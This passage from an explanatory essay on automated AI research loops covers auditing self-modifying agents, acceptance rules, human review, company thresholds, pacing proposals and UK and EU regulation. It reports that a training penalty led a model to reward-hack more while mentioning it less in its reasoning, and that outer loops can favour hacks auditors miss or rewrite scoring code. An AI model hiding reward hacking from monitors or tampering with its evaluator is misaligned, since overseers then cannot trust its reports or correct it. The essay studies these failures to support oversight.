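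To find out, researchers could remove one change at a time and test the agent again. Srikanth and colleagues used 223 external runs per agent, so removing each of the seven accepted rewrites in turn would take 1,561 runs. Testing every combination would take more than 28,000. Some combinations wouldn't run, since later rewrites build on earlier ones, and many differences would be too small to separate from noise.

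Learned numerical update rules such as DiscoRL are harder to read but in some ways easier to test. An auditor can feed the rule chosen inputs, such as the same rewards multiplied by ten, and see how its output changes. In 2020 Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues examined neural networks trained to act as optimisers on three small tasks, and reported in *Reverse Engineering Learned Optimizers Reveals Known and Novel Mechanisms* that the networks had learned familiar techniques, such as momentum and limits on very large gradients. Their result is encouraging, but a rule for reinforcement learning has many more inputs than those optimisers did, and no set of tests covers all of them.

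An outer loop can also search for update rules written as short programs. Lion, an optimiser found this way, keeps a running average of the gradients and uses only the sign of a mix of that average and the latest gradient. An auditor can prove from the formula that, for all inputs, every weight moves by the same amount at each step, apart from weight decay. Such proofs aren't possible for most of what AIDE₈₅ does, because its behaviour depends on a language model's replies. So the length of a program and what it calls matter more to an auditor than whether it is written in code or in weights.

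### When tuning damages the evidence

Many audits of language models rely on the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, where models often mention the shortcuts they take. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training error at Google that made this evidence less reliable. Training accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the written reasoning as well as the answers.

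Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solutions showed 26% more signs of reward hacking. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

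Suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start, and that 26% more signs of hacking means 26% more hacks. Hacks would then have risen to 126, and hacks the reasoning didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. An auditor relying on the reasoning would have found 89 hacks at the start and 80 at the end, and might have concluded that the model had improved.

In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the model stopped mentioning it in the other run because of the penalty, though it rests on two small runs. The effect could also differ between models, because some are better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

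An outer loop could do similar damage without any penalty during training. Suppose it rejects every candidate with a shortcut mentioned in its log. If ten candidates take shortcuts and the logs of six include a mention, the loop removes those six and keeps the four that an auditor is least likely to catch.

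## What limits can people set on such a loop, and what do they cost?

People can restrict which files an outer loop edits, how it gets its score, how large its budget is and which of its changes are kept. Every restriction prevents some failures but also rules out some improvements.

### Edit scope and the evaluator

Karpathy's agent may edit only train.py, which puts the validation text and the scoring code off limits. But Python code can replace a function in memory, so a training script that runs in the same process as the scoring function could change the score without editing the scoring file. It is safer for the training script to save its model and exit, and for a separate program, whose files the agent has no permission to change, to load the model and score it.

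The performance lost by narrowing the scope depends on the tuner. In the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, Qwen 27B lost nearly all of its gain over the default when it could change only 14 settings instead of the whole script. But TPE did better with those 14 settings than Qwen did with the whole script, so a developer who was free to choose the tuner lost no performance on that task by limiting the scope. The loss is greater when the best changes can't be written as settings. In AIDE², the outer loop could rewrite the agent's whole harness, and Srikanth and colleagues fixed only the rule for comparing agents, the language models and the budgets. No list of numerical settings would have included a new search method or a new way of summarising past attempts.

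A narrow scope also doesn't make the permitted edits harmless, since altering 2.5% of the training images was enough to ruin a classifier.

Locking the evaluator prevents the loop from raising its score by rewriting the test, but it also preserves any bugs in the test. The AIDE² agent that patched a faulty scoring script could not have done so with a fully locked evaluator, and later agents would have kept losing credit for correct work. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent report the fault and have a person repair it between runs. Srikanth and colleagues also cite work in which the evaluators evolve together with the agents they score. This may keep the tests demanding, but it makes later scores hard to compare with earlier ones.

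### Budgets and rollback

A fixed budget limits how much compute a loop can use and how many candidates it can find that score well by chance. The developer has to cap every level separately, because a five-minute limit on each run doesn't stop an outer loop from starting another thousand runs.

A tight budget biases the loop towards whatever works with little money or computing. Under the budgets in AIDE², Gemini 3 Flash matched or slightly beat the more expensive language models tested on the selection tasks. That made it a sensible choice for the experiment, but a larger budget might have favoured a different model. A developer can reduce this bias by giving the finalists a longer trial. Giving ten finalists an hour each takes as much computing as 120 five-minute runs, slightly more than a night of autoresearch.

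Rollback returns the loop to an earlier version after a bad change. It takes few resources for code but many for model weights, and it only helps if somebody notices the problem. AIDE² accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. Suppose someone discovered after the run that the step-28 rewrite let agents read private data. Going back to the step-6 agent would discard five of the seven accepted rewrites and all 72 proposals from step 28 onwards, which took nearly six days of an eight-day run. Removing only the faulty code would save some of that work, but the later rewrites may depend on it, so the repaired agent would need a new grade.

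Rollback can't retrieve data that an agent has sent over the internet or make used validation examples fresh again.

### Proof, statistical tests and better scores

The Gödel machine, a theoretical program design that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003, has the strictest rule for accepting a change. The program contains axioms about its own code, hardware, environment and goal, and part of it searches for proofs. It may rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that making the change now gives a higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.

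The machine may be able to prove that a new sorting routine is beneficial if the routine provably returns the same output in fewer steps and speed matters to the goal. But no theorem shows that halving a learning rate will improve a particular neural network, and nobody could prove the benefit of AIDE²'s rewrites, because their effects depend on a language model's replies. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements also can't be proved from a given set of axioms, so the machine may have to reject beneficial changes. Even a valid proof establishes benefit only as the axioms define it. If they define utility as the validation score, a rewrite that exploits a bug in the scoring code could be provably beneficial.

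Practical systems test changes instead of proving that they help, and most accept any change that beats the best score so far. Suppose an outer loop makes 99 proposals, each exactly as good as the original agent, and grades every agent once, so that only chance separates their scores. The second agent has a one-in-two chance of setting a new best, the third has a one-in-three chance, and so on. The expected number of false acceptances is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2. AIDE² accepted seven of its 99 proposed rewrites, though some of the 99 crashed and got no grade. The number of acceptances is therefore much weaker evidence of progress than the gains on the external benchmarks.

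A lucky grade also makes later improvements harder to accept. After 100 gradings of equally good agents, the best recorded grade is about 2.5 standard deviations too high on average. A new agent that is one standard deviation better has less than a 10% chance of beating that grade. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single noisy comparison can derail the rest of the search, and an inflated grade is one way this could happen. Grading the current best agent again for every comparison removes the problem but doubles the number of gradings.

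A statistical gate accepts a change only if luck is an unlikely explanation. With a 5% test, 99 worthless proposals still have a 1 − 0.95⁹⁹, or 99%, chance of producing at least one false acceptance. Dividing the 5% by 99 gives a threshold of about 0.05% per proposal, which keeps the chance of any false acceptance below 5%. The price is more gradings. To detect a true gain of d standard deviations with 80% probability, each agent needs about

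n = 2(z + 0.84)² / d²

gradings, where z is the cutoff of the one-sided test. For d = 1, a 5% test has z = 1.645 and needs about 12 gradings per agent, while a 0.05% test has z = 3.29 and needs about 34. A gain half as large takes four times as many.

| Rule | Gradings per agent | Expected false acceptances in 99 | Chance of accepting a true gain of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the best grade so far | 1 | 4.2 | 76% at first, under 10% by the end |
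| 5% test | about 12 | 5 | 80% |
| 0.05% test | about 34 | 0.05 | 80% |
| Proof | none | 0, if the axioms are true | depends on whether a proof exists and the search finds it |

AIDE² took eight days to propose and grade 99 rewrites. Grading each one 34 times, one after another, would take about nine months, and the incumbents would need repeated gradings as well. Running the gradings in parallel saves time but not money. Someone with a fixed number of gradings has to test fewer rewrites. If that number is enough to test 99 rewrites with a 5% chance of false acceptance for each, it is enough for only about 41 when the chance of any false acceptance has to stay below 5%.

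Screening proposals first reduces the number of gradings needed. If the loop grades every proposal and the incumbent four times and drops the proposals that don't score higher than the incumbent, it removes half of the worthless ones. Even including the fresh gradings used to test the rest, the total falls by about 38%, while the chance of accepting a true gain of one standard deviation falls from 80% to about 74%. This seems a good trade in most searches. REUSE, the procedure described earlier, also saves data by comparing two models on the same examples.

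The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Srikanth and colleagues discuss, drops the proof requirement but keeps an archive of earlier agents. Because the search can branch from any of them, one wrongly accepted change doesn't determine every later agent. The drawback is that the search uses some of its budget on agents that currently look worse.

### Human approval

A person can catch problems that no score measures, such as a script that copies private data. Whether people can keep up depends mainly on which changes they read. Karpathy's test produced 700 experiments in two days and kept 20. At ten minutes per change, reading all 700 would take 117 hours, and reading the 20 would take a little over three. But the rejected changes would already have run without being read, so people who approve only the kept changes also need a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach.

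Waiting for approval also slows the loop. If AIDE² had stopped for up to a day after each of its seven acceptances, its eight-day run could have taken up to 15 days. The search could continue while a reviewer read the change, but the work done in the meantime might have to be thrown away if the reviewer rejected the change.

Human review is harder inside the large laboratories. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, cites an employee of a leading AI company who described using internal tools to generate about a thousand training environments for future models. At ten minutes each, one reviewer would need more than four working weeks to check them all. If 2% were faulty, a reviewer who read 50 at random would have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one faulty environment, but would still miss most of the faulty ones.

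AI tools can speed up the reading too. Toner and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that Claude Code lets its security engineers resolve problems three times as fast as manual scanning, which took 10 to 15 minutes. But tracing a known fault is easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar change is safe. Even if all review became three times as fast, a team that used to read everything could read only 30% of the work once its volume grew tenfold.

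These are illustrations, because companies publish very little about how long their staff spend reviewing. Toner and colleagues describe the public evidence on automated AI research as "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". They expect automation to produce fewer outputs that people can understand and to leave less time for reading them, since competition pushes companies to move fast. That is plausible, but a company could check it by recording how many accepted changes a person had read, how long they spent reading, and how often they rejected a change.

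### Company thresholds

The limits above apply to individual loops, but companies have mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its "High" threshold for self-improvement at a model that helps every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024, as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. One way to reach the "Critical" threshold was to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a threshold at a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

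Speed is a sensible measure but a late signal. Three months at five times the 2024 pace would bring 15 months' worth of progress before anyone could be sure that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI partly dealt with this by adding an alternative test, whether the model is a research agent better than human scientists, which doesn't require waiting for the speed-up.

Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, proposes that laboratories watch for early warning signs and pause if they see any before protective measures are in place. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) sets two thresholds and recommends safeguards for developers to adopt before reaching each one.

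An article on a Chinese business site, Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), objects that OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans start from capabilities and catastrophic risks and don't break up the loop itself. Its alternative has five levels:

| Level | What the AI does | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary research assistance | None beyond existing rules |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolation and stored logs |
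| 3 | Proposes hypotheses and changes its own structure | Restricted resources and permissions, compulsory external tests |
| 4 | Does most of the research process | A special licence and continuous audit |
| 5 | Improves itself fully | No unsupervised development |

The scheme would also separate the stages of the loop so that no single system controlled them all, and would require human approval for every major change. These requirements are closer to the technical limits discussed above than to the company thresholds. The boundaries between levels would be hard to apply, though. Autoresearch has a fixed goal, which fits level 2, but its agent also invents changes to a model's architecture, which sounds more like level 3. External tests for every overnight run on one graphics card would cost far more than the runs.

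### Waiting periods

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a limit on the outermost loop, in which each model helps to build the next. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for legislation. He suggests that a much more capable new model should not be used to improve future models for an initial 60 to 90 days. Meanwhile, Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the full wording, which covers "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models".

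A waiting period gives people time to test a model before its work goes into the next one. Its weakness is that it's hard to define which work has to wait. A repair to shared training software helps both safety and capability research, and an outsider would need detailed usage records to tell which one a model had been working on.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much delay such limits would cause. In his group's model, a 60-to-90-day wait on every improvement, starting in January 2027, delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait delays the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians of very wide ranges, and they depend on the model's assumptions about how strongly gains compound.

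Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Although six weeks is longer than 14 days, Lifland's model suggests that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. Research continued during the pause, so most of the progress wasn't lost. Stopping one training run therefore slows a loop much less than keeping the newest model out of the research.

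The delay still has a commercial cost. Lotz quotes Amodei's remark that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The delay also weakens Huxiu's July claim that no leading company had on its own slowed development because of risk.

### Government guidance

On 30 November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Technical primer* on the subject. It covers the steps developers can take and the evidence that would let people outside the companies track how much of the research AI is doing. It notes that people "still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue". It warns that faster progress could outpace work to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards.

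This is advice, and AISI had written in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee sees the lack of compulsion as a problem. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee's report, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework, including insufficient controls on training and on the internal use of unreleased models, no independent verification of safety claims, and no power to halt deployment. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when a company and AISI disagree about whether a model is safe.

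The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets a numerical threshold for models, not for the searches that produce them. A general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties, if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in total. According to an introductory passage, that total includes "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The passage doesn't mention the discarded runs of an outer search.

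Whether trial runs count can decide whether a self-tuned pipeline exceeds the threshold. Suppose the final run takes 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and the search before it made 200 trial runs of 2 × 10²² each. The trials add 0.4 × 10²⁵, bringing the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, while the final run alone is below it. The argument for excluding discarded runs is that they contribute nothing directly to the final weights. The arguments for including them are that the developer ran them to improve the final model, and that excluding them would encourage developers to move computing from the final run into the search.

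### Are such limits needed, and could anyone enforce them?

People who want limits set now argue that the loop will speed up just as people stop watching it. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, points out that the laboratories intend to hand over AI development to AI, which means "necessarily less and less human oversight". The newsletter The Attack Surface interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies and universities, 20 of whom ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample is small, and researchers who agree on the risk may disagree about what to do about it.

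Häggström finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. Even if we are six more generations of models away from losing control, and no progress happens during each wait, the policy gains 84 days. He wants Anthropic to stop whether or not its rivals do. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible and then an international agreement, because he thinks making advanced AI safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

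Some of the experts at Toner and colleagues' workshop, however, saw AI-assisted research as a mundane extension of existing tools, comparable to the switch from machine code to modern programming languages. If they are right, isolation, tests, logs and code review may be enough. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* doesn't go that far, and favours a targeted policy without "hysterics". The essay starts from Amodei's estimate that human researchers make computing power about four times as effective every year. Automated researchers might raise that to 4.8 times, to eight times or, in an extreme case that the essay considers unlikely, to 40 times. At 4.8 times, a strict limit would hold back little progress, but there would also be little reason to have it. At 40 times, both the danger and the benefits lost to a strict limit would be enormous.

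Because nobody knows which case is real, the Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends deciding in advance which kinds of automated research would be too risky, and moving resources to other work only if a threshold is crossed. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* similarly argues for building the option to slow down while taking the lost benefits seriously. Preparing in this way is more attractive than an immediate ban if the warning comes early enough. It may not, since the workshop's participants concluded that an extreme acceleration might be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

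Another objection is that limits would be hard to enforce. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most developers of the most advanced models are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. It has called for evidence on a global convention in 2027, when the UK holds the G20 presidency. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also wants a G20 deal that year, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

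The objection is much stronger for small loops than for large ones. Anyone with one graphics card can run autoresearch overnight, and no inspector would know. A loop that trains frontier models needs large data centres and many employees, so a government can inspect it. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could also watch it from inside the company, but only in countries that had agreed to let them in.
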